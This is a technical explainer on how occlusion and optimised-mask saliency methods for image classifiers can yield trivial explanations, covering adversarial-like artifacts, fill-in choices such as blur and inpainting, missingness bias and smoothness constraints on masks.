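# Preventing trivial explanations in occlusion and perturbation methods for image classifiers

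## How occlusion explanations work and how they become trivial

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a number, the class score, for every label it has learned. In most networks, a final step called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The scores don't show which parts of the image produced them, so people use a saliency map, an array that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the model's output. The map is usually displayed as a coloured overlay on the image.

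Occlusion and perturbation methods build this map by hiding part of the image, running the classifier again and recording how the class score changes. If covering a dog's face sharply lowers the score for "dog", the face presumably mattered. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they need no theory of what happens inside the network. But when an optimiser chooses what to hide, it can find ways to change the score that have nothing to do with the dog. If it does, the result is a trivial explanation, which is a mask or map that meets the method's objective for a reason other than the image content the classifier uses.

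### The sliding grey square

The simplest occluder is a plain grey square. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used one to test an eight-layer convolutional network they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They placed the square at one position, recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct class, then moved the square and repeated this across the whole image. The map shows the recorded probability for each position of the square.

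One test picture showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the output depended most on the wheel, although the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car.

The user still has to choose the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Its occlusion maps also mark regions that raise the score when hidden, possibly because they contain a competing object. The square's fill can also vary. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

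It is hard to mislead oneself with a sliding grey square, because the square is the same at every position and isn't fitted to a particular network's weaknesses. It may still add evidence of its own, since grey patches are unusual in photographs. The resulting map is also coarse, and the method hides only one place at a time. If a picture contains two dogs, hiding either one leaves the other visible, so the map may show very little.

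### The optimised mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser find the region. Their tool is a mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 laid over the image, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 hides it. With a constant colour as the fill-in (the content that replaces hidden pixels), the masked image at pixel $u$ is

$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0 .$$

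Here $x_0$ is the original image, $m(u)$ is the mask value at pixel $u$, and $\mu_0$ is an average colour. A mask value of 0.5 mixes the image and the colour equally. Fong and Vedaldi also tried noise and blur in place of the average colour, and blur became their default.

The deletion game is the search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse:

$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{1}-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

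The optimiser searches for a mask that lowers $f_c$, the classifier's score for class $c$ on the masked image. The other term adds up $1-m(u)$ over all pixels, which measures how much the mask hides. Without it, hiding the entire picture would be a perfect solution. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the score must drop to justify hiding each additional pixel.

The preservation game turns this round. It looks for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when all else is hidden:

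$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

Now the size term counts what stays visible, and the minus sign rewards a high score.

The preservation and deletion games can select regions of different sizes. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, ran both on a photograph of seals. Part of one seal's face was enough for a "seal" score above 90%, but destroying the prediction required removing a much larger region. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found instead that the deletion game generally gave sparser masks. The difference is probably due partly to how much evidence the image repeats, since any one of several seals can support the prediction.

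Trying every mask is infeasible, since even a grid of 28 by 28 cells, each on or off, allows $2^{784}$ of them. Gradient descent avoids this by using one backward pass through the network to compute how fast the objective would change if each mask value rose slightly. The optimiser moves all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, then computes the rates again. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 such steps on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, starting from a centred disc just large enough to suppress the score almost completely. In their opening example, the score for "flute" fell from 0.9973 to 0.0007. The method remains standard, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes it in its taxonomy, with a penalty for ragged masks added to the objective.

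### Why the same search finds adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly and on purpose, so that a classifier mislabels it while a person sees no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced the first ones for deep networks by minimising

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l),$$

where $r$ is the change to the image $x$, and the loss is small when the classifier assigns the wrong label $l$ that the experimenter has chosen. On AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier, they turned correctly classified pictures into "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065. Random changes are far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that people could hardly read the figures still left 51% of them correctly classified, and tailored changes roughly one sixteenth as large brought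 accuracy to zero. What matters is the direction of the change, and finding directions is exactly what gradient descent does.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's decision. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and every input shifts by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\varepsilon n$ times the average size of a weight. Each shift can be invisible, but an ordinary network input has about 150,000 values, and the effects add up. A change of 0.007 per value was enough to alter GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient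 step of close to the smallest possible length very probably flips the decision. The theorem requires smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers. It does not cover trained classifiers, but it suggests that the weakness does not depend on peculiarities of the training data.

The deletion game has the same form as the objective of Szegedy and colleagues: a penalty on the size of the change plus a term for the classifier's output. A little algebra makes the likeness exact. The masked image equals $x_0 + r$ with

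$$r(u) = (1-m(u))\,(\mu_0 - x_0(u)),$$

so every mask is a perturbation. The one restriction is that a pixel can move only towards the fill-in colour, and with some fifty thousand pixels to choose from that still leaves a great deal of freedom. The size penalty offers less protection than one might expect. In a mask of 224 by 224 values, lowering every value from 1 to 0.99 costs as much as completely hiding 502 pixels, a square about 22 pixels wide. For the price of a small patch the optimiser can touch the whole image.

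*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) makes the same comparison and adds that the problem gets worse at higher resolution, where there are more mask values to adjust. The paper draws on its authors' experience with their own mask optimiser, I-GOS, which tended to break up the important features just enough to lower the score without covering them. The region it marked therefore often failed to restore a confident prediction by itself. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) treats this as a general rule that optimising a network's input without constraints produces results outside the domain of natural images.

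### The demonstrations of 2017

Fong and Vedaldi published two of these failures alongside the method. GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of an espresso with a score of 0.9964, and the optimised mask reduced that score to 0.0000 by adding highly structured swirls along the rim of the cup. For a photograph of a maypole, the score fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000, but the mask left the pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks do extremely well in the deletion game, yet neither explains why GoogLeNet recognised an espresso or a maypole. The maypole mask used a constant colour as its fill-in, which makes hard contrasts easy to produce. Its listed settings include Fong and Vedaldi's usual weight on smoothness, so that penalty did not prevent the marks.

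Dabkowski and Gal multiplied a picture of a tabby cat by a mask whose effect was almost imperceptible, and the classifier no longer recognised the cat. A user who saw only the scores before and after masking would conclude that the mask had removed something essential.

These are single pictures chosen to illustrate a danger, so we can't tell from them how often masks go wrong. But two groups working in parallel encountered the same problem, and both built defences against it into their methods from the start.

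### Four pixels

Explanations can become trivial even without fine patterns or half-transparent masks, as a toy case shows. Suppose an image has four pixels and a linear classifier adds up their contributions, assigning class A if the sum is positive and class B if it is negative.

| Pixels kept | Contributions | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | +3, +2, −1, −2 | +2 | A |
| First two | +3, +2 | +5 | A |
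| Last two | −1, −2 | −3 | B |

Hidden pixels contribute zero, which is the most neutral fill-in possible. The full image belongs to class A, yet keeping only the last two pixels gives −3, which seems to support class B, even though the mask only hides pixels and alters none. If a logistic function converts the sums into probabilities, the full image gets 0.88 for A and the two remaining pixels get 0.95 for B, so the false explanation looks more convincing than the correct prediction.

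A size penalty does not help here, because the mask for B is as small as the mask for A. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point for linear classifiers that any set of inputs whose contributions have a positive total certifies one label, while a set of only the inputs with negative contributions certifies the other. The image did contain evidence for B, but the mask hid the stronger evidence that outweighed it in the full sum.

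### Kinds of trivial explanation

The swirls and the marks in the sky are artifacts, patterns created by the mask or its edges that themselves change the model's output. Artifacts can be as obvious as the black or grey border around a masked region, which *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* warns is itself a salient feature for a convolutional network.

A separate problem is that the fill-in can introduce new evidence, even with a perfectly smooth mask. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, the classifier may treat a region painted green as grass and raise its score for "giraffe", an animal often photographed on grass. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) still lists unnatural artifacts among the usual faults of fixed fill-ins, and *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) avoids fill-ins altogether by switching off parts of the model instead of parts of the image.

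Mask leakage occurs when the shape or position of a mask carries information about the class, whatever the visible pixels contain. For example, a bird-shaped hole in a mask suggests a bird even if only sky is visible through it. Gupta and colleagues distrust masked images mainly because the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal.

Masks can also be made to justify any label, as in the four-pixel case. Gupta and colleagues did this with real photographs from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. For a picture of a bird, their classifier gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They then optimised a mask for "frog", and the frog score, averaged over different numbers of visible pixels, was about 0.71. If a method can produce such a mask for a wrong label, a similar mask for the correct label explains little, so later methods use explanations of wrong labels as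 a check.

Maps that trace the image's edges fail in another way, since they may hardly depend on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some existing saliency methods gave results independent of both the model and its training data, and compared them to edge detectors, which need neither. The fault is typical of certain gradient-based methods, whereas an optimised mask at least depends on the classifier through the class score in its objective. The fault is easy to miss without a randomisation test, because outlines of objects look like good explanations and score well on tests of whether the map lands on the object.

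### Whether an artifact is an explanation

The explanations in these cases are arguably not false, since GoogLeNet does stop recognising the espresso when the swirls appear. Gupta and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They argue that the word "artifact" has no meaning if one refers only to the network and its data, because a pattern that looks like an artifact to a person may be relevant to the network's decision.

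*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that an explanation can look like nonsense and still be faithful to the model. Carter and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images by repeatedly removing those that mattered least to a classifier's prediction. ResNet20, a 20-layer network, was 92.5% accurate on both the full test images and these subsets, while four people averaged 19% on the subsets. New networks trained only on such subsets also reached about 92.5%, compared with 50% when the pixels were chosen at random. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy after training on a tenth of the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals, and that a faithful explanation of such a model should therefore look like nonsense.

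This argument is good against judging maps by their looks, but weaker as a defence of any mask that moves the score. The remnants contain only original pixel values, but so do the two pixels that prove class B. The remnants also transfer badly. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, while three other networks trained on full images reached only 26% to 29%. Retraining restores the accuracy, but the first network determined which pixels survived, and their positions may have passed its prediction on to the new network, which would be mask leakage. High accuracy after retraining does not rule this out.

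Fong and Vedaldi had already answered this objection. They grant that artifacts are interesting and informative about a network, but they aim to describe the classifier under normal operating conditions, where images with such patterns appear with negligible probability. The swirls show what could break the classifier, but the user wanted to know why it recognised the espresso in a photograph that had no swirls.

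A non-trivial explanation can still mark an unexpected part of a picture. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask marked the spoon and not the jar of sauce. When they edited the picture by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a similar case in a network meant to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, where a later mask optimiser called iGOS++ marked printed characters in the corner of the images. Given an image with only the character and a blurred chest, the network still returned COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data improved its performance on new images. The spoon and the characters were both in the original pictures, and in each case a separate test confirmed the mask's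 result.

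## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

Removing pixels from an image is harder than deleting a word from a language model's input, because a convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, and every position in the grid must hold a number. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) see no clear justification for any of the usual substitutes. Black is popular because zeros seem like a neutral input, but the choice becomes arbitrary when only part of the image is black or when the network adds constants to its sums.

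Any second image $a$ can fill in the hidden pixels. It replaces the average colour $\mu_0$ in the masking formula, so pixel $u$ becomes $m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1-m(u))\,a(u)$.

Every fill-in brings some introduced evidence, meaning evidence that comes from $a$ and not from the photograph. Dabkowski and Gal's green patch, which suggests grass and therefore a giraffe, is an unusually clear example.

### What should stand in the hole

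Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define what a perfect fill-in would achieve. If $x_r$ is the hidden region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the image, the score without the region is an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big].$$

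Suppose the mask hides a sheep in a meadow. If four out of five such meadows have only grass in that spot, and the classifier scores "sheep" at 0.05 for those and 0.95 for the rest, the average score is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. If the hidden region were filled with grey instead, the score could be almost anything.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for photographs. Prediction difference analysis, a 2017 method described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, approximates it for one patch at a time, but needs a second model to estimate what the patch probably contained. The fill-ins that take less computation don't use a second model.

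### Flat colour, noise and blur

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how well different fill-ins hide an object. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, filled the hole and ran the Inception v3 classifier on the results. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with content painted by a generative network and 4.4% with noise. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better fill-in, since a strange enough one can cause a wrong prediction whatever it hides, and the background alone may justify a guess at the species.

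Filling a region with a flat colour removes everything inside it but leaves the outline, and the colour may resemble that of a real object. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, masked objects exactly along their outlines and tested ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Blacking out sunglasses lowered accuracy too little because the black shape still looks like sunglasses, so a user would underrate their importance. Blacking out a prairie grouse, a brown bird, lowered accuracy too much because the network often labelled the black shape "black grouse".

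Grey can also lower the classifier's score when it covers only the background. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's pictures, covering part of a freight car cut the score for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, cut it to 0.003. A map based on these two results would rank the background as more important than the car.

For noise, $a(u)$ is a separate random value at every pixel. Noise hides content thoroughly, but it allows the same sharp contrasts as a constant colour, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it creates artifacts more easily than blur does. When Chang and colleagues ran the same kind of mask optimiser with a random fill-in, the masks contained odd lines away from the object. Dabkowski and Gal combine a random colour with noise and resample the combination during training, which makes it harder for a mask to exploit one filling.

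Blur replaces the region with a smoothed copy of itself. Fong and Vedaldi vary the width of the smoothing from pixel to pixel, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Blurring hides texture and fine detail and leaves few hard edges for the optimiser to use. Colours and layout remain, however, and Dabkowski and Gal warn that these may be most of the evidence for a seashore or a mountain range. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, and the classifier's average score for the original class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

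That leftover score distorts both games. In the deletion game, even a mask that hides everything can't bring the score down for some pictures. In the preservation game, the blurred surroundings help keep the score up, so the sharp region looks more sufficient than it is. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a network may tolerate blur in a region it still relies on heavily.

### Pixels from another photograph

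A piece of another photograph has natural texture and destroys the original content. In real pictures, the contents of a region depend strongly on its surroundings, since water surrounds boats and faces sit on shoulders. If they were independent, pieces drawn at random from other photographs would give the ideal average exactly. The donor photograph may also contribute an object, such as a dog's ear that appears in the middle of a harbour and counts as evidence for "dog". Averaging over many donors dilutes the effect of each but requires one run of the classifier per donor, and every composite image still has a seam.

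### Generated content

An inpainter is a generative network that fills a hole in an image with plausible content based on the visible pixels around it. Chang and colleagues built a mask optimiser called FIDO around DeepFill, an inpainter from 2018. In the preservation game, FIDO stores the probability that each pixel stays visible. At each step it draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities, fills the hidden pixels with DeepFill, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. After 300 steps, which take about a minute on one graphics card, the probabilities serve as the saliency map.

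These masks contain only zeros and ones because an inpainter needs each pixel to be either kept or replaced. When Chang and colleagues thresholded Fong and Vedaldi's continuous masks to use them with DeepFill, the maps changed drastically depending on the threshold.

Chang and colleagues also compared fill-ins within FIDO, using a ResNet and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure crops the picture to the marked region, enlarges the crop and gives lower, better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognises. Grey scored 0.84, blur 0.77, noise 0.73, the average of nearby visible pixels 0.54 and DeepFill −0.02. But DeepFill came last on a second test, which checked whether a box around the marked region matched the object. It failed on 57.0% of the photographs, compared with 53.1% for grey and 46.9% for a fixed box in the centre of every image. Chang and colleagues reply that a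 few informative details need not fill a box drawn around a whole animal. This is fair, since DeepFill's maps also had the smallest share of their area outside the object's box. However, the case for DeepFill then rests largely on a measure that favours small regions.

Agarwal and Nguyen added the same inpainter to three existing methods and tested them on ResNet-50. The share of wrongly located objects fell from 41.9% to 39.0% with the sliding square and from 28.1% to 26.6% with LIME. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the patches' scores.

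The third method was Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask, where most of the drop in error came from changing the procedure, not from the inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the optimisation with a procedure that grows the mask two pixels at a time, still using blur, and the error fell from 29.4% to 24.4%. Adding DeepFill lowered it to 24.0%. The inpainter had a larger effect on the deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the class score as pixels are removed in order of importance. The new procedure lowered the deletion score from 0.165 to 0.153, and DeepFill lowered it further to 0.131.

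The two groups disagree about whether the preservation game or the deletion game works better with a generator. Chang and colleagues chose preservation because their deletion masks contained more artifacts. A deletion mask can raise the score of any of 999 wrong classes, while a preservation mask has only one right class to keep. Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because DeepFill had learned to continue a background into a hole. When they gave it only a bird and had it fill in the whole background, it added feathers and beaks there. Both observations can be true, so the better game probably depends on what the inpainter has learned to fill in.

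### LIME with a newer inpainter

*Inpainting Insights* repeats the LIME experiment with LaMa, an inpainter that handles large holes better. The paper first tries eight fixed rules for filling the hidden superpixels: black, and seven colours computed as means or medians of the superpixel, its neighbours, the image border or the whole picture. On a photograph of a band-aid, LIME ranked the band-aid first with LaMa but with none of the eight rules. The test used a single picture on which ordinary LIME was known to fail, so it shows that all eight rules can fail on the same image but gives little evidence of how often they do.

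The broader comparison uses Inception v3. To measure realism, the paper makes five masked versions of each of 10,000 photographs and computes the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal activations on real and altered images. Lower scores mean more realistic images. LaMa scored 6.7, filling each superpixel with its mean colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill, an older inpainter, scored 56.5. DeepFill was therefore less realistic than flat colour by this measure, which is a good reason to check a generator on the actual masks before trusting it.

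The explanations improved less. The average cropping score over 100 photographs improved from −1.63 with plain LIME to −1.82 with the best LaMa setting, but the spread between photographs was more than 1. The time per explanation rose from 4.4 to about 12 seconds.

Inpainting made LIME less stable. Over ten runs with different random masks, agreement between rankings was 0.89 for plain LIME, 0.85 with LaMa and 0.72 with DeepFill, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agarwal and Nguyen, however, had found that DeepFill made LIME more consistent. The different baselines may explain part of this disagreement. Their plain LIME filled hidden superpixels with grey, and the classifier assigned about a fifth of the masked images to just three classes, including "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". The 2026 version filled each superpixel with its own mean colour, which looks much less like a puzzle. Inpainting also fills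 the same superpixel differently depending on which others are hidden.

### When the generator paints the object back

In one picture from *Inpainting Insights*, the mask covered three rose hips but missed a thin rim around them, and LaMa used the rim to reconstruct the fruit. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips. But across all the test photographs, a margin of 3 pixels scored best and a margin of 8 scored worse than no margin, probably because a wide margin also hides parts of the neighbouring superpixels.

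Balasubramanian and Feizi raise a harder case. If a mask hides a dog's snout, an inpainter may paint another snout, since that is the most likely completion. This is correct under the averaging formula, because the rest of the dog makes a snout almost certain and hiding it loses hardly any information. But if a classifier used only snouts, its score would barely change, and the map would mark the snout as unimportant. Occlusion with a perfect inpainter therefore measures how much a region adds to what the rest of the picture shows. A user who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses needs a fill-in that destroys the content. The deletion game partly avoids the problem, because the mask can grow until no part of the dog is left for the inpainter to complete.

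Generators also have biases. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to repaint image regions as the class the classifier ranks second. It leaves out some of ImageNet's finer-grained classes because Stable Diffusion can't depict them properly, and it repaints at most half of each image because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds another object. Chang and colleagues accept that an explanation that relies on a generator can't be better than the generator, and they expect this limit to rise as generators improve.

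Filling the hidden pixels with generated content is most convincing when the generator produces the alternative the user has in mind. For example, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A doctor who asks why a scan looks diseased wants to compare it with a healthy one.

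### Inputs the classifier never trained on

The freight car's score probably collapsed because the classifier had never trained on photographs with many grey patches. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half the squares black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the labels that changed had no connection with the picture. Filling the squares with average or random colours did about as badly, while blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

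Balasubramanian and Feizi masked images with grey squares and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of masking, from none to the whole image. The average was 0.240 when the squares were placed at random and 0.374 when they covered the most important regions first. Random masking did more harm because scattered squares look like a crossword, whereas covering the important regions first produces a solid block.

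Vision transformers can process an image with the hidden pixels left out altogether. They cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can drop the ones for hidden patches. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer, ViT-S, usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class when tokens were dropped. However, a token is either present or absent, so gradient descent on a continuous mask doesn't work, and the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal where the hole is.

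Black pixels can mislead transformers too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a ViT-B16 correctly labelled "tumor". After they blacked out irrelevant patches, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which blanks the hidden area again at every layer and pads its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values to avoid a sharp border. On their measure, it scored 0.577 for squares in random places, more than twice the score for grey. The weights stay the same, but the computation differs somewhat from the deployed network's.

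Missingness bias carries over into explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the maps for different colours agreed little better than random maps would. They also optimised masks following Fong and Vedaldi, with black as the fill, and then removed the patches those masks ranked highest. The predictions changed no faster than when random patches were removed. The masks may still have had some value, because the test blacked out patches in the same biased network, where even a good mask might have done no better than random choice.

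### Whether unfamiliar inputs invalidate an explanation

The defence that artifacts really do change the score also applies to grey squares. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this defence for any single trained model, but object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in training, the model's output depends largely on the random initial weights and on settings the designer happened to choose.

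Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. Replacing a word with a mask token that never occurred in training means that every importance score is a comparison with an output that the training data never shaped. Replacing pixels with grey puts an image classifier in much the same position. The results of their text experiments are also a reason to be cautious about generators, because filling in missing words with a language model often lowered accuracy by 10 points more than the best simple method did.

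### Training on masked inputs

The direct remedy is to train the classifier on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text that kept its label but only 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of fill-in made little difference. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out. After retraining, its predictions were much more stable under masking, and LIME's maps clearly beat random ones.

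The averaging formula suggests why this works. The usual training loss is lowest when the output equals the probability of the label given the input. For a randomly masked photograph, that is the probability given the visible pixels, so a well-trained network returns roughly the ideal average without an inpainter. But an optimiser doesn't hide pixels at random, so its masks may still differ from the random ones used in training. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches handled grey well but still used the outline of the masked region for classes such as sunglasses.

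Hase and colleagues also noticed that explanations of the retrained models often scored worse than those of ordinary models. They think this is because a search can more easily push an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar. Some of the high scores that masks achieve on ordinary classifiers may therefore be trivial successes.

Retraining produces a different model, and Jain and colleagues stress that a finding about the retrained network might not hold for the original. The same concern applies when retraining is used to score maps. A builder can avoid the problem by deploying the retrained network and accepting the small loss of accuracy, but that option isn't open to an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use.

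Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that needs less computation and leaves the classifier frozen. They fit a linear transformation $R(z) = Wz + b$ to its raw class scores $z$, so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the clean one. On medical data this was often competitive with retraining, although retraining remained better for the brain scans. The explanation still describes the classifier plus the correction. The fitting also has a weakness when a mask covers the tumor, because the target is still "tumor" even though the evidence is gone.

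Maps can change with the fill colour alone, so it is sensible to repeat an explanation with a second, very different fill-in and distrust any region that appears with only one of them.

| Fill-in | What it hides well | What it leaves or adds | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | All content in the region | Outline, hard edges, a colour that may suggest a class | For a quick first map, repeated with several colours |
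| Noise | All content in the region | Outline, sharp contrasts | As a second opinion on a map made with blur |
| Blur | Texture and fine detail | Colours and layout | For optimised masks, if blurring the whole image brings the score close to zero |
| Another photograph | All content in the region | The donor's objects, seams | When there is time to average over many donors |
| Inpainted content | Whole objects against a simple background | Repainted parts, the generator's biases | When the mask covers whole objects and the inpainter suits the type of image |
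| Dropped tokens or layer masking | All content, with little or no substitute | For tokens, the position of the hole | When the user can change how the network processes its input |

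## Limiting the shape and size of the mask

Artifacts can still occur with a realistic fill-in, because the optimiser determines the pattern in which original and replacement pixels meet. Restricting the mask removes most of this freedom. A restricted mask can still follow the outline of a dog's face, but it can't form a fine pattern within the fur. Fong and Vedaldi argue that a mask fitted to the peculiarities of one network doesn't resemble any natural change to a photograph, and that a simple, regular mask is harder to fit in this way.

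### Total variation

The usual restriction is a penalty on total variation (TV), the summed differences between neighbouring mask values. Dabkowski and Gal compute it as

$$TV(m)=\sum_{u\sim v}\big(m(u)-m(v)\big)^2 ,$$

where $u\sim v$ stands for two adjacent pixels, either side by side or one above the other, and the sum counts each such pair once. A 4 by 4 grid has 12 pairs of each kind.

| Mask on a 4 by 4 grid | Share of the picture kept | Neighbour pairs that differ | TV |
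|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of 0s and 1s | 50% | 24 | 24 |
| Left half 1, right half 0 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A size penalty is the same for these masks, while the total variation (TV) penalty is six times as large for the checkerboard as for the solid half. On a 224 by 224 grid, it is 446 times as large.

The half-transparent mask in the last row has a TV penalty of zero, and faint patterns have a very small one. If the checkerboard alternates between 1 and 0.99, its TV on the small grid falls from 24 to 0.0024. Fong and Vedaldi cube the differences instead of squaring them, which makes the penalty on faint patterns even smaller. With their usual smoothness weight of 0.01, a faint checkerboard over all 50,176 pixels of the larger grid would add only about 0.001 to the objective, while the class score can fall by almost 1. Cubing also favours blurred edges,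 because a drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the penalty if it happens in a single step but only about 0.06 if it is spread over four equal steps.

A TV penalty also doesn't rule out a pattern that improves the score by more than it adds to the penalty. This may be why the marks in the sky of the maypole picture survived. Dabkowski and Gal found that a mask optimised for one image needs a large TV penalty to keep artifacts out, which makes the mask blurry and imprecise.

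### Coarse masks

Fong and Vedaldi therefore also reduce the number of values the optimiser controls. It adjusts a grid of 28 by 28 values, or 784 instead of 50,176. The method then enlarges the grid by a factor of 8 in each direction and blurs it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so each value controls a soft patch about 8 pixels wide. The mask can no longer be a checkerboard of single pixels, even if that would lower the score. They also shift the mask slightly at random during optimisation, which makes exact positions less useful.

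A coarse mask reduces the risk of a trivial explanation but doesn't remove it, because coarse patterns are still possible. Gupta and colleagues later supported both restrictions with a proof and with measurements showing that smoother masks make wrong labels harder to justify.

### Extremal perturbations

An objective with penalties for size and roughness adds these to the classifier's score, although the three quantities have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that different weights on these terms give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. They replace both penalties with constraints. Most of their experiments use blur as the fill-in and VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014.

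The user first fixes the area. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the $N$ pixels, the optimiser looks for the smooth mask of that size with the highest class score:

$$m_a=\underset{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\lVert m\rVert_1=aN}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sufficiently smooth masks. To enforce the area, the method sorts all the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with an ideal list $r_a$, which contains $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones:

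$$R_a(m)=\lVert \operatorname{sort}(m)-r_a\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a mask has four pixels and should keep half of them. Sorting the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, whose squared distances from 0, 0, 1 and 1 add up to a penalty of 0.22. A mask of 0.5 everywhere has the right total but a penalty of 1. The sorted penalty therefore discourages the half-transparent masks that TV allows. Its weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during 1,600 steps. The exact weight should matter little, because Fong and colleagues set it high enough for the mask to satisfy the constraint almost exactly.

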